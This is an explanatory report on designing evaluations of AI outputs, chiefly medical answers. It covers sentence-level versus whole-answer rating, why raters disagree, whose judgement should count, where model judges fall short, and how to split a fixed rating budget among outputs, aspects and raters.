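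It is also unclear whether rating fewer aspects helped by reducing mental effort. In some of the experiments, raters wore a device that vibrated at random intervals, and researchers measured how long they took to switch it off, which should be longer when the rating takes more effort. Rating fewer aspects made no detectable difference to these times, even when it improved the ratings. The device may not have been sensitive enough, or a short list may have helped because raters knew what to look for.

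*Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing clinical skills, advises that the quality of ratings decreases as the number of aspects increases. However, the experiments compared rating two aspects with rating six or seven, so they can't show where the decline begins or establish a maximum for every task. There is also no good reason to think that people can perceive only one or two aspects. Earlier research had suggested this about examiners, but *Workplace-based assessment* reports that 34 supervisors of trainee GPs considered a wider range when they thought aloud while rating, though they differed in how they judged performance.

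People who read chatbot answers may handle more aspects than examiners can, because they can reread a sentence. But raters in ABC-Eval's first trial found four to nine labels at a time too many.

Raters may also get tired over a session, even if the form is short. As a precaution, researchers often limit how much each person rates, as they did with HelpSteer's volunteers. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) describes limiting each crowdworker to 20 texts to reduce bias.

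The medical team could measure fatigue by planting known errors at random points in each session. If doctors caught 80% of them in the first hour and 60% in the third, the sessions would be too long. It would also be a warning sign if doctors gave every aspect the same score, answer after answer. Faster ratings would be harder to interpret, because doctors also speed up as they get used to the task.

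### Rating whole answers or single sentences

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence on how finely to rate medical answers. It used 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app, each with one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Three physicians from a group of six rated each of the 300 answers for correctness, relevance to the question and whether it communicated risks.

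The physicians rated answers in two ways. In *coarse* rating, they judged the answer as a whole. In *fine-grained* rating, they judged up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer, each highlighted and judged in the context of the full answer. Both used a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". The researchers later merged the five points into three because the finer distinctions added variation but no useful information.

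| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Agreement on communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |
| Confidence in the ratings (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.40 |
| Ease of following the instructions (1 to 5) | 3.05 | 2.56 |

Bologna and colleagues also combined the sentence ratings into one yes/no verdict per answer for each aspect. A single incorrect sentence made the answer incorrect, but an answer passed on relevance if at least one sentence was relevant, and on communicating risks if at least one sentence mentioned a risk. Agreement on these verdicts was 0.88 for correctness, 0.29 for relevance and 0.27 for communicating risks. The improvement for risks therefore depended on how they combined the ratings.

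Sentence-level rating took nearly twice as long as rating whole answers. At these speeds, one doctor could rate about 1,500 whole answers in 100 hours, or 780 sentence by sentence. In a survey afterwards, the doctors described sentence-level rating as more mentally demanding but less frustrating, though with only six people these differences could easily be due to chance.

The high agreement on correctness needs careful interpretation. The researchers used Randolph's kappa, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa but assumes that people guessing at random would use all the labels equally often. With three labels, chance agreement is always one third. But nearly all the sentences in this study seemed correct, and the average correctness score was about 0.97 out of 1. Two people who labelled 97% of sentences correct at random, without reading any of them, would agree on about 94%. Their Randolph's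 kappa would be

$$\frac{0.94 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.91$$

The physicians' 0.90 therefore shows that they rarely disagreed, but they may not have agreed on which sentences were wrong. Cohen's kappa adjusts for how common each label is, although it can be very low even when raters disagree on only a few items. Bologna and colleagues preferred Randolph's kappa because they thought it better captured agreement among experts. A team would need answers with known errors to find out whether sentence-level rating helps doctors catch mistakes.

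Physicians may also be less consistent when rating sentences than when rating whole answers. When they rated six answers again at the end of the study, they gave the same correctness rating 97% of the time for whole answers but 86% for sentences. The difference was not statistically significant.

The level of detail also changed which answers scored best. When raters judged whole answers, the physician-written ones scored 0.78 for correctness, well below GPT-4 (0.92) and Llama (0.93). When raters judged each sentence separately, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, above GPT-4 (0.98) and Llama (0.93). The physicians' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters had confused length and presentation with correctness. If so, rating single sentences reduced a kind of halo effect. Raters judging whole answers may instead have marked the short ones down for leaving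 something out, which they couldn't see from individual sentences. The study didn't test either explanation.

### Why the best level of detail depends on the aspect

A rater can often check a factual claim, such as "Isotretinoin is not an antibiotic," without considering the rest of the answer. Rating each sentence separately also makes it harder to skim past a claim, and developers can see which sentence to fix. An earlier study of summaries likewise found higher agreement when raters judged smaller units of a summary for faithfulness to the source.

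Relevance depends more on how the parts fit together. One patient in the study asked what causes ringworm, and the physician's answer gave the cause and ended with a sentence about treatment. Most people would probably say the answer addresses the question. They may disagree about whether the last sentence is relevant, since it doesn't explain the cause but is useful to someone with ringworm. One of the physicians found highlighted sentences tricky because they still had to consider the context.

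Missing warnings are hard to judge at either level, because there is no sentence to highlight and a rater who reads the whole answer has to think of what it should have said. Bologna and colleagues suggest trying checklists of risks. For a question about isotretinoin and pregnancy, the list could include severe birth defects and the need for contraception, and the rater would only have to look for each item. Someone would have to write the list for each question, as physicians did for HealthBench.

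Clarity and tone probably suit whole-answer rating too. Advice can be hard to follow because of the order of its sentences, even when each one is clear. But a single cruel remark could ruin the tone, so a team might ask for one score and let raters mark any sentence that lowered it.

The team also needs a rule for combining sentence ratings, and small mistakes can add up. Suppose a doctor wrongly marks 2% of correct sentences as incorrect. If one sentence marked incorrect fails the whole answer, a correct answer with six sentences has an 11% chance of failing ($1 - 0.98^6$). A second doctor could check the failures before the team counts them.

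Rating only some of an answer's sentences takes less time than rating all of them. Bologna and colleagues found that scores based on three sentences per answer had a correlation above 0.8 with scores based on six, and they estimate that rating three takes about as long as rating the answer as a whole. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the three sentences were among the six, so it would be about 0.71 ($\sqrt{3/6}$) even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated. Better evidence for rating three sentences is that physicians' correctness ratings varied less than when they rated whole answers.

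Checking three sentences per answer may be enough to estimate a system's average accuracy, but not to find a rare, dangerous mistake. If an answer has eight sentences and one contains a wrong dose, a random sample of three has only a 38% chance of including it. For dose safety, the medical team should have doctors check every sentence that mentions a dose. The doctors should also compare those sentences, because an answer might give two doses that are each acceptable alone but contradict each other.

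## Who should rate which aspect, and what does disagreement mean?

Two doctors who disagree about whether 100 mg is safe for a particular patient can't both be right, but two patients who rate the same answer differently for tone can both be right if one likes blunt advice and the other doesn't. A coefficient such as kappa doesn't distinguish these cases, so a team needs to find out what caused a disagreement before acting on it.

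### Four causes of disagreement

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, and signal, which comes from raters' own beliefs and experiences. Designers should fix the sources of noise, and record and analyse the signal. Teams need to divide noise further, because inattentive raters and vague questions need different remedies.

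| Cause | Example | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater marks every answer "clear" without reading it | The rater misses planted errors, or changes labels when an answer comes round again | Discard the ratings, or shorten the sessions |
| Unclear definition | Asked if an answer is "complete", one doctor expects it to list side effects and another doesn't | Disagreement falls after the team rewrites the question | Define the aspect and supply missing information |
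| Missing expertise | A layperson accepts a dose that a doctor would reject | Trained raters agree with each other but not with untrained ones | Ask people who have the knowledge |
| Different values | One patient finds a warning about alcohol caring and another finds it preachy | Both give the same label again and can explain it | Keep both labels and decide whose view should count |

Of the causes of disagreement, carelessness is the easiest to confuse with an unusual opinion. For the *DICES Dataset*, a collection of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) removed 19 of 123 raters for poor work, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Speed alone is weak evidence of carelessness. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read pairs of responses, found no link between reading less of a response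 and disagreeing more with other raters.

Removing people because they disagree with the majority is riskier still, since it also removes anyone with a sincere minority view. Asking raters to judge some answers twice helps to distinguish these people from careless raters. But people who have no opinion may also change their ratings, even if they read carefully, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding such ratings or giving them less weight. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere differences from errors.

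Definitions can leave room for disagreement even among experts. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians agreed much less about whether an answer communicated risks than about whether it was correct, perhaps because the rating question didn't list the risks. Unclear prompts can also cause disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced some disagreements between raters to prompts with two reasonable interpretations, where each response answered a different interpretation.

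### Why physicians disagree on HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) looked for these causes in the ratings OpenAI had used to check HealthBench's model judge, where physicians marked criteria as met or not met. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of judgements were "met", two physicians choosing labels at random in those proportions would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, assuming every case had two raters, as 94% did.

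A few careless or harsh physicians can't explain the disagreement. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information mattered more. In a separate process, physicians had classified some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

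| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---:|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge is unsettled | 13.4% |
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Unsettled medical questions caused no extra disagreement, perhaps because physicians can agree that a response should admit what medicine doesn't know. But if a patient asks about a dose without giving their age, one physician may assume the patient is an adult, while another may want the response to ask. A team can reduce this kind of disagreement by adding the missing details to its test prompts or by telling raters how to treat responses that don't ask for them.

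It shouldn't expect much from this, because the three categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest remains unexplained. Some of it may be inconsistency within each physician, but no physician rated the same case twice, so the study couldn't measure this. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies and, for one borderline category, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

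The analysis found that physicians disagreed about as often inside their apparent specialty as outside it. However, the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had rated, so they could easily have missed a real effect of expertise. All the raters were physicians, so the comparison doesn't show whether laypeople could replace them.

### Extension, evidence and authority

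Knowing why raters disagree doesn't settle whose answer a developer should use. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons for acting on a rater's judgement:

- **Extension.** Raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every output. If the designers disagree with a rater, they can simply overrule the rating.
- **Evidence.** Raters report on something that doesn't depend on the designers, such as whether a claim is true or whether a community finds a phrase offensive. The designers then have a reason to change their own minds.
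- **Authority.** Raters help to decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions count because of who made them.

These roles call for different rating tasks. The table separates evidence about facts from evidence about opinions, as Coyne does.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community | Authority |
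|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample |
| Typical question | Which response fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
| Check on quality | Match with the designers' labels, or rater agreement | Rater agreement | How well the sample represents the community | How fairly the team chose the raters |
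| Result to use | Usually the majority verdict | Usually the majority verdict | The share of raters who gave each answer | Whatever rule is fair, often majority vote |

A majority verdict makes sense for facts if raters are right more often than not. Suppose three doctors each judge a dose correctly 80% of the time and make independent errors. The majority will then be right in

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 \approx 0.90$$

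or 90% of cases. If three laypeople are each right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right in 35%. Adding more of them would make the verdict worse, and they might agree with each other quite well.

Many projects mix the roles without saying so. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with them. But they instructed raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could reasonably wonder whether to judge harmlessness by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why rater agreement is often low.

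A developer can also mislead the public by presenting its raters as representatives of the population while overruling them whenever it disagrees. It then seems to share responsibility for the system's behaviour but keeps full control.

Coyne mainly recommends dividing rating into aspects and giving each one the raters, instructions, checks and aggregation method that suit its role. This costs more than running a single task, and someone still has to decide how much each aspect should count, which Coyne treats as another judgement to assign to a role. For example, the designers or a representative panel could decide whether kindness can make up for vagueness.

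### Correctness, offensiveness and house style

For each aspect, Coyne looks at what makes a judgement right. Whether a drug is toxic at a given dose doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so judging correctness requires evidence. The medical team should ask doctors to rate correctness, have them look things up, and test them on answers with known errors. If two doctors disagree about a dose, the team should investigate before averaging their answers.

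Offensiveness depends on what a community thinks. If 30% of patients find a phrase about obesity insulting, a majority verdict would record the phrase as inoffensive and lose the result the team paid for, which is the 30%. Low agreement between the patients isn't a fault in the ratings, and training the patients to agree would make their answers less representative.

House style is mostly for the designers to decide. Coyne argues that they have property rights in their product and a reputation to protect, and that outsiders have no comparable claim over whether the product sounds excited or neutral. The medical team can write a style guide, label some examples and stop using raters who keep departing from the guide. But raters may know more than the designers about what customers like.

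"Tone" in a medical answer could therefore mean whether the answer follows the style guide, which the team's editors should judge, or whether it makes patients feel foolish, which patients should judge. If the team asked only one question about tone, it wouldn't know which of these a low score referred to.

### Harmfulness combines several roles

Coyne uses harmfulness to test whether one rater can fill two roles. Extension and authority don't combine, because choosing raters who match the designers removes the independence that would give the raters authority. Extension and evidence also usually conflict, because raters would have to follow two standards, unless the designers' own policy is to follow the evidence. Evidence and authority can work together, as they do in a jury, whose verdict people accept both because it tends to be right and because its members were chosen fairly.

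Suppose a patient asks how many painkillers would be dangerous, and the assistant gives a number. "Is this answer harmful?" combines at least four questions:

| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the number right, and what would happen to someone who took that many? | Doctors or pharmacists |
| Does the answer insult or stigmatise people who have considered suicide? | People with that experience |
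| Does it break the company's policy? | Raters trained on the policy |
| Should an assistant give this information to anyone who asks? | The developer or a representative panel |

Asking separate questions removes most of the confusion, but some answers depend on others. A panel can't sensibly decide whether to allow the AI's answer without knowing how dangerous the information is, so the doctors should rate the danger first and the panel should see their findings.

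Coyne's distinctions also don't settle who should answer the last question. Reasonable people disagree about it, and no outside standard settles it. Leaving it to the developer keeps responsibility in one place, while a panel gives the decision more democratic legitimacy. But Coyne says that raters gain authority only if they are a random or representative selection and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgements, so a group of available contractors would not be enough.

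### What averaging conceals in the DICES ratings

Most rating projects use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to show how groups differ. For DICES-350, part of a larger dataset, Aroyo and colleagues had 123 US raters each judge all 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity. After they removed raters whose work was poor, 104 remained.

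Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations. A single "yes" made the verdict unsafe. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

The company's own safety experts also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority verdict in 34% of cases. In 30%, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. How to interpret this disagreement depends on the raters' role. The experts write the rating guidelines, so if raters stand in for the company, the crowd made many mistakes. If raters speak for the public, the company's standard is stricter than the public's. And if some of the harms are matters of fact, the experts may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is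 right.

A majority verdict also hides who was in the minority. The final pool of 104 raters included 22 Latine raters. A panel of three drawn at random from that pool would have no Latine rater 49% of the time and a Latine majority only 11% of the time. If Latine raters saw a danger that others didn't, the panel's majority verdict would rarely reflect it.

Comparing one characteristic at a time can hide differences too. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), neither ethnicity nor gender made much difference to safety ratings by itself, but together they did. White and South Asian women reported more safety risks than men in the same groups, while East Asian women were much less likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe. These invented figures show how such differences can cancel out when the groups are the same size:

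| Share calling a conversation unsafe | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Group B | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A difference between groups on a single conversation may be noise. If a third of a group's 22 raters call the conversation unsafe, the margin of error on that share is about 20 percentage points. Averaging over 350 conversations removes some of this noise, but the same 22 people rated all of them, so a few unusually strict raters could still make the whole group look strict.

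### Model judges and group differences

Averaging can also make a model judge look like a better substitute for people than it is. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a statistical test of whether a model judge can replace human raters, and applies it to DICES-350. Four model judges passed when the test compared them with panels from the whole pool. When it compared them with each of 13 demographic groups, only one passed for every group. Two failed only for Latine raters, and the fourth failed for Latine raters and two other groups.

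All these failures were narrow, and a judge that has to pass 13 tests is more likely to fail one by chance. Three judges failing for the same group is less likely to be chance, although similar models may share the same errors.

Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group may not solve the problem. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tested this on DICES with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model's predictions became less accurate as the groups became more specific, and were generally worse for less common ethnic groups, which a small human panel is most likely to miss.

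### Which aspects a program or model judge can rate

Some aspects don't need a judge, because a program can count words, check that an answer includes an emergency number, or find every sentence that mentions a dose. The program applies the same rule every time, but it checks only what someone programmed it to check. For example, it could confirm that an answer contains the words "see a doctor" and miss that the full sentence is "There is no need to see a doctor."

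Model judges can handle looser questions, but their reliability varies by aspect. Two studies of SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, allow a rough comparison. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's scores with the experts'. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured how well five recent judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed with each other on a small part of SummEval.

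| Aspect | GPT-3.5 and experts (Pearson correlation) | Five recent judges with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coherence | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Relevance | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Fluency | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The columns measure different things, so the numbers in a row aren't comparable. Fluency comes last in both columns, even though grammar might seem the easiest aspect for a language model to judge, possibly because most of the summaries were fluent and there were only small differences to agree about.

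Han and Kim average the judges' agreement with people over each dataset's aspects. On SummEval, the five judges' combined scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.50 with the experts' scores. On USR, a set of chatbot replies rated for six qualities, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.73. These averages could hide poor agreement on one aspect.

Even when correlations are reported separately for each aspect, the models and human raters may not have been given the same task. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) examines three studies that asked models to rate SummEval summaries for fluency. One study used the original definition but added a confusing reference to "disfluency", another used its own definition, and the third gave none. The experts compared five summaries at a time, while the models scored them one by one or in pairs. A low correlation could therefore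 mean that the model judged fluency badly or that its task differed from the experts' task.

### Model judges can confuse aspects

Hu and colleagues tested whether models rate the aspect they are asked about. They took 1,000 texts, mostly summaries and paraphrases, and made 18 kinds of change, each intended to damage one aspect. Forty people checked a sample. When they had detailed definitions, their judgements of which aspects were damaged matched the researchers' expectations 94% of the time. The table shows how far some of the changes lowered GPT-3.5's scores.

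| Change to the text | Aspect that should suffer | Drop in score | Aspect that shouldn't | Drop in score |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammar | 3.65 | Simplicity | 1.30 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | Fluency | 2.80 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.15 | Grammar | 0.17 |
| A missing sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | Coherence | 0.09 |

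The model rated a text as much less fluent when it contained a false statement, which resembles the halo effect in human raters. The tiny drop for a missing sentence is more worrying for a medical team, because a judge like this would barely lower its score for a missing warning.

GPT-4 was better at noticing damage but worse at ignoring it when rating other aspects. More detailed definitions hardly changed GPT-3.5's behaviour. Telling models to consider only the stated aspect helped slightly and inconsistently. These models are now several generations old, and GPT-4 produced the altered texts, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about current judges. The medical team could easily repeat the test by deleting a warning from 50 good answers and checking whether its judge lowers the score for completeness but not for clarity.

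### When judges agree with each other but not with people

A team might take agreement between several model judges as a sign that they can be trusted, and try to increase it by clarifying the rubric. Han and Kim tested this idea on SummEval, HealthBench and USR:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the SummEval and USR rubrics into small criteria. With HealthBench's existing 34, this made 75.
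2. Five model judges applied the criteria to a fifth of the material, and the researchers measured how often the judges disagreed on each one.
3. The editor rewrote the most contested criteria, 23 in all. It saw examples on which the judges had split and the reasons they had given, but no human ratings.
4. The judges scored the rest of the material with the old and new rubrics.

Any rewriting might improve agreement, so as a control the editor also rewrote 23 criteria chosen at random from those it hadn't selected. Agreement with people is measured differently for each dataset (Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's rank correlation for USR), so the figures are comparable only within a dataset.

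| Dataset | Rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SummEval | Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| SummEval | Contested criteria rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| SummEval | Other criteria rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | Original | 0.375 | 0.681 |
| HealthBench | Contested criteria rewritten | 0.362 | 0.659 |
| HealthBench | Other criteria rewritten | 0.359 | 0.665 |
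| USR | Original | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| USR | Contested criteria rewritten | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| USR | Other criteria rewritten | 0.678 | 0.748 |

On SummEval, rewriting the contested criteria raised agreement between judges by 0.069 (95% CI 0.046 to 0.092). Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (CI −0.037 to 0.021). There is no evidence that the rewrite made judges agree more with the experts, though a small improvement is still possible.

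This probably happened because the editor had to guess what an ambiguous criterion meant. Suppose a rubric asks whether a summary covers "the important points", and some judges count background while others count only the main event. Rewriting the criterion to include background will make the judges agree more, but they will be rating the wrong thing if the experts meant only the main event. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous criteria, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

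Rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement in the other datasets, so they don't confirm the pattern. On HealthBench, the editor changed only five of the 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the test items. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, and may have interpreted its wording the same way.

Han and Kim had also planned to have simple programs assess some criteria by checking for repetition, cut-off endings, formatting faults and overlap with the source. The editor found no program that matched any of the 75 criteria, so the study has no results on how well programs would have done.

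In one failure from a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response correctly but recorded the wrong result. The HealthBench criterion required that the response *not* ask follow-up questions. The model explained that the response had asked them and therefore failed, then marked the criterion as met. A team could avoid some errors of this kind by wording criteria so that "yes" always means the same thing.

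### A test for assigning each aspect

Before assigning an aspect, a team should ask who has the knowledge or standing to judge it. If someone else or a model will do the rating, the team should also ask how that rater's agreement with those people was checked. For example, a model's agreement with crowdworkers is not enough to show that it can rate dose safety.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a statistical procedure for this check that requires only a modest set of human-rated examples. The judge's agreement with qualified people should be compared with their agreement with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement on HealthBench ranges from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the model judge. But physicians mostly agree about clearly good and clearly bad responses, so a judge could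 reach a respectable average on easy cases alone. The team should therefore look at borderline answers and rare dangers separately.

For the medical assistant, the assignments might look like this:

| Aspect | Who can judge it | Possible substitute | How to check the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | Doctors who look up the facts | Model judge with a reference list of doses | Count how many planted wrong doses it catches |
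| Completeness | Doctors | Model judge with a list of required warnings | Remove warnings from good answers and see whether its score falls |
| Relevance | Laypeople who have read the patient's question | Model judge | Compare its labels with theirs on the same answers |
| Clarity | Patients, including weak readers | Program that estimates reading difficulty | See whether its scores predict which answers patients can explain back |
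| Respectful tone | Patients from each group the assistant serves | Model judge | Compare its ratings with each group's separately |
| House style | The team's editors | Trained raters or a model judge | Compare with the editors' labels on new answers |

The team should repeat these checks when it changes the judge or the assistant, because a judge that caught the old system's mistakes may miss new ones. The team can also combine many model ratings with a smaller number of human ones. If the judge passes the checks on relevance but overlooks missing warnings, the team can use it to rate relevance and leave the doctors more time to rate completeness.

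## How should a fixed budget be divided among outputs, aspects and raters?

The medical team has 100 hours of rater time, or 6,000 minutes. Every extra question on the form and every extra rater per answer reduces the number of answers the team can evaluate. The team can calculate the effects of each choice with two formulas, one for time and one for error.

### Time and error

Suppose $K$ raters judge each of $N$ outputs, and each rater judges $m$ aspects. If reading an output takes $r$ minutes and judging one aspect takes $a$ minutes, then

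$$\text{total time} = NK(r + ma)$$

Let $r = 2$ minutes and $a = 0.5$ minutes. These values are invented, but they imply that a form with three aspects takes 3.5 minutes, close to the roughly four minutes physicians took in Bologna and colleagues' study. A form with two aspects takes three minutes, so the team can collect 2,000 ratings, while a form with eight takes six minutes and allows only 1,000. An aspect that requires looking up a dose would take longer than half a minute, so a team should time its raters before using this calculation.

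The error formula is for the average score on one aspect. Scores vary because outputs differ in quality, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{output}}$, and because raters make errors, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$. If the outputs are a random sample and the errors are independent, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{output}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{NK}$$

The table applies this to the two-aspect form, with an output variance of 0.5 and an error variance of 1. It gives the 95% margin of error in points on a five-point scale.

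| Raters per output | Outputs | Variance of the average | Margin of error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.00075 | ±0.05 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.00100 | ±0.06 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.00175 | ±0.08 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.00300 | ±0.11 |

The budget fixes the total number of ratings, $NK$, so rater error contributes 0.0005 in every row. Only the first term of the formula changes, and it grows as the number of outputs falls, so one rater per output is best whatever the two variances are.

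Rating more outputs, with fewer raters on each, also helps find rare dangers. Suppose one answer in 200 contains a dangerous dose and a doctor notices 60% of these doses. With a budget of 2,000 ratings, 2,000 answers could each be rated by one doctor. About ten would contain a dangerous dose, and the doctors would find about six. If five doctors rated each answer, the same budget would cover only 400 answers. The doctors would find almost every dangerous dose, but there would be only about two.

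A similar rule holds for comparing systems. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that to identify the more accurate of two yes/no classifiers, it is best to label more examples once each rather than take a majority vote on fewer. Suppose classifier A is right on 60% of the examples where the two classifiers disagree, and each rater labels an example correctly 80% of the time. With one label on each of 300 such examples, A has about a 98% chance of scoring higher. With three labels on each of 100, the majority label is right more often than a single label, but A's chance falls to about 95%.

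### When outputs are scarce or expensive

The formula assumes that an extra output costs only rating time. That may be true of a chatbot's everyday conversations, but someone may have to write each test question and look up what a good answer needs. If preparing an output takes $c$ minutes and one rating takes $t$, the variance is smallest at

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c}{t} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{output}}}}$$

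With 12 minutes of preparation and three-minute ratings, this gives 2.8 raters per output, or about three. The team could then cover 285 questions with a margin of error of ±0.11, only slightly smaller than the ±0.12 from one rater on each of 400 questions.

If every answer gets only one rating, the team also can't measure how much raters agree. It could have a second doctor rate 100 of the answers to estimate the error variance and leave the rest with one rating.

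### Lasting differences between raters

The error formula leaves out lasting differences between raters. A strict doctor gives low scores all week, and having that doctor rate more answers doesn't cancel this out. If $J$ raters share the work equally and their strictness has variance $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$, the variance of the average score gains a third term, $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}/J$.

The third part can be much larger than the rest. If $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ is only 0.1 and five doctors do all the rating, it is 0.02, more than 25 times the 0.00075 in the table. The margin of error grows from ±0.05 to ±0.28. With 20 doctors, each rating a quarter as many answers, the margin would be ±0.15. The team should therefore recruit more doctors before deciding how many should rate each answer.

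Strictness matters less when the team compares two systems, because the same doctor can rate both. A strict doctor marks both down, so the difference between their scores stays about the same.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested such designs on machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages from professional translators, with three translators rating every system's output for each document. Translators often differed in how harshly they rated, for instance in whether they considered an error minor or major.

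The researchers then simulated smaller evaluations by drawing subsets of these ratings. For each design, they calculated how often a repeat would agree with the first evaluation about the direction of *every* statistically significant difference between systems. They recommend:

- giving one rater all the systems' outputs for the same input;
- giving each rater an equal share of the work;
- collecting one rating per output, which they compared with two ratings on half as many documents.

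Riley and colleagues also weakly recommend rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread. This helped most when the design didn't follow their other advice. They warn that other tasks may have different sources of noise, which could change the advice on single ratings.

### Long forms and split forms

With one rater per output, the margin of error is ±0.054 for a two-aspect form and ±0.076 for an eight-aspect form, so adding six aspects widens it by only about 0.02 points. The bigger risk is that raters judge each aspect less well when there are more of them, as happened in some of the experiments with medical examiners.

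Split forms reduce this risk by giving each rater only some of the eight questions, but raters then spend more of their time reading.

| Aspects per form | Minutes per form | Completed forms | Ratings per aspect |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2,400 | 300 |
| 2 | 3 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,500 | 750 |
| 8 | 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With two aspects per form, raters spend 4,000 of the 6,000 minutes reading, compared with 2,000 for the full form, so each aspect gets half as many ratings. Splitting the form reduces the number of ratings only because reading takes time, so the reduction is larger when outputs are longer.

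To make up for this, the shorter form's ratings have to be much more accurate. The full form gives each aspect a variance of $(0.5 + 1)/1{,}000 = 0.0015$. With 500 ratings, the error variance $e$ would have to satisfy

$$\frac{0.5 + e}{500} = 0.0015$$

so $e$ must be 0.25. The shorter form has to remove three quarters of the error variance, because it can do nothing about real differences between outputs. In terms of agreement between raters, the intraclass correlation would have to rise from 0.33 to 0.67. If outputs varied more than rater errors did, even perfect ratings wouldn't be enough.

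An improvement this large is possible but hard to rely on. When Novikova and colleagues used separate tasks, agreement rose by more than this in one case but stayed low in another.

Split forms look better if long forms also cause *bias*, an error that shifts the average in one direction. For example, if answers are usually clear but less often correct, the halo effect may raise the average score for correctness, and more ratings won't remove this error. The usual measure of total error is the variance plus the squared bias. Suppose the short form's ratings have the same error variance as the full form's but no bias. The short form then has a total error of 0.003, and the full form has 0.0015 plus its squared bias. The short form is better if the full form's bias exceeds 0.04 points, which is small on a five-point scale.

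Ito and Kashima's comparison doesn't show whether such a bias is common. Joint rating hardly changed their workers' average score, but that average covered all the aspects, so upward and downward biases could have cancelled each other out.

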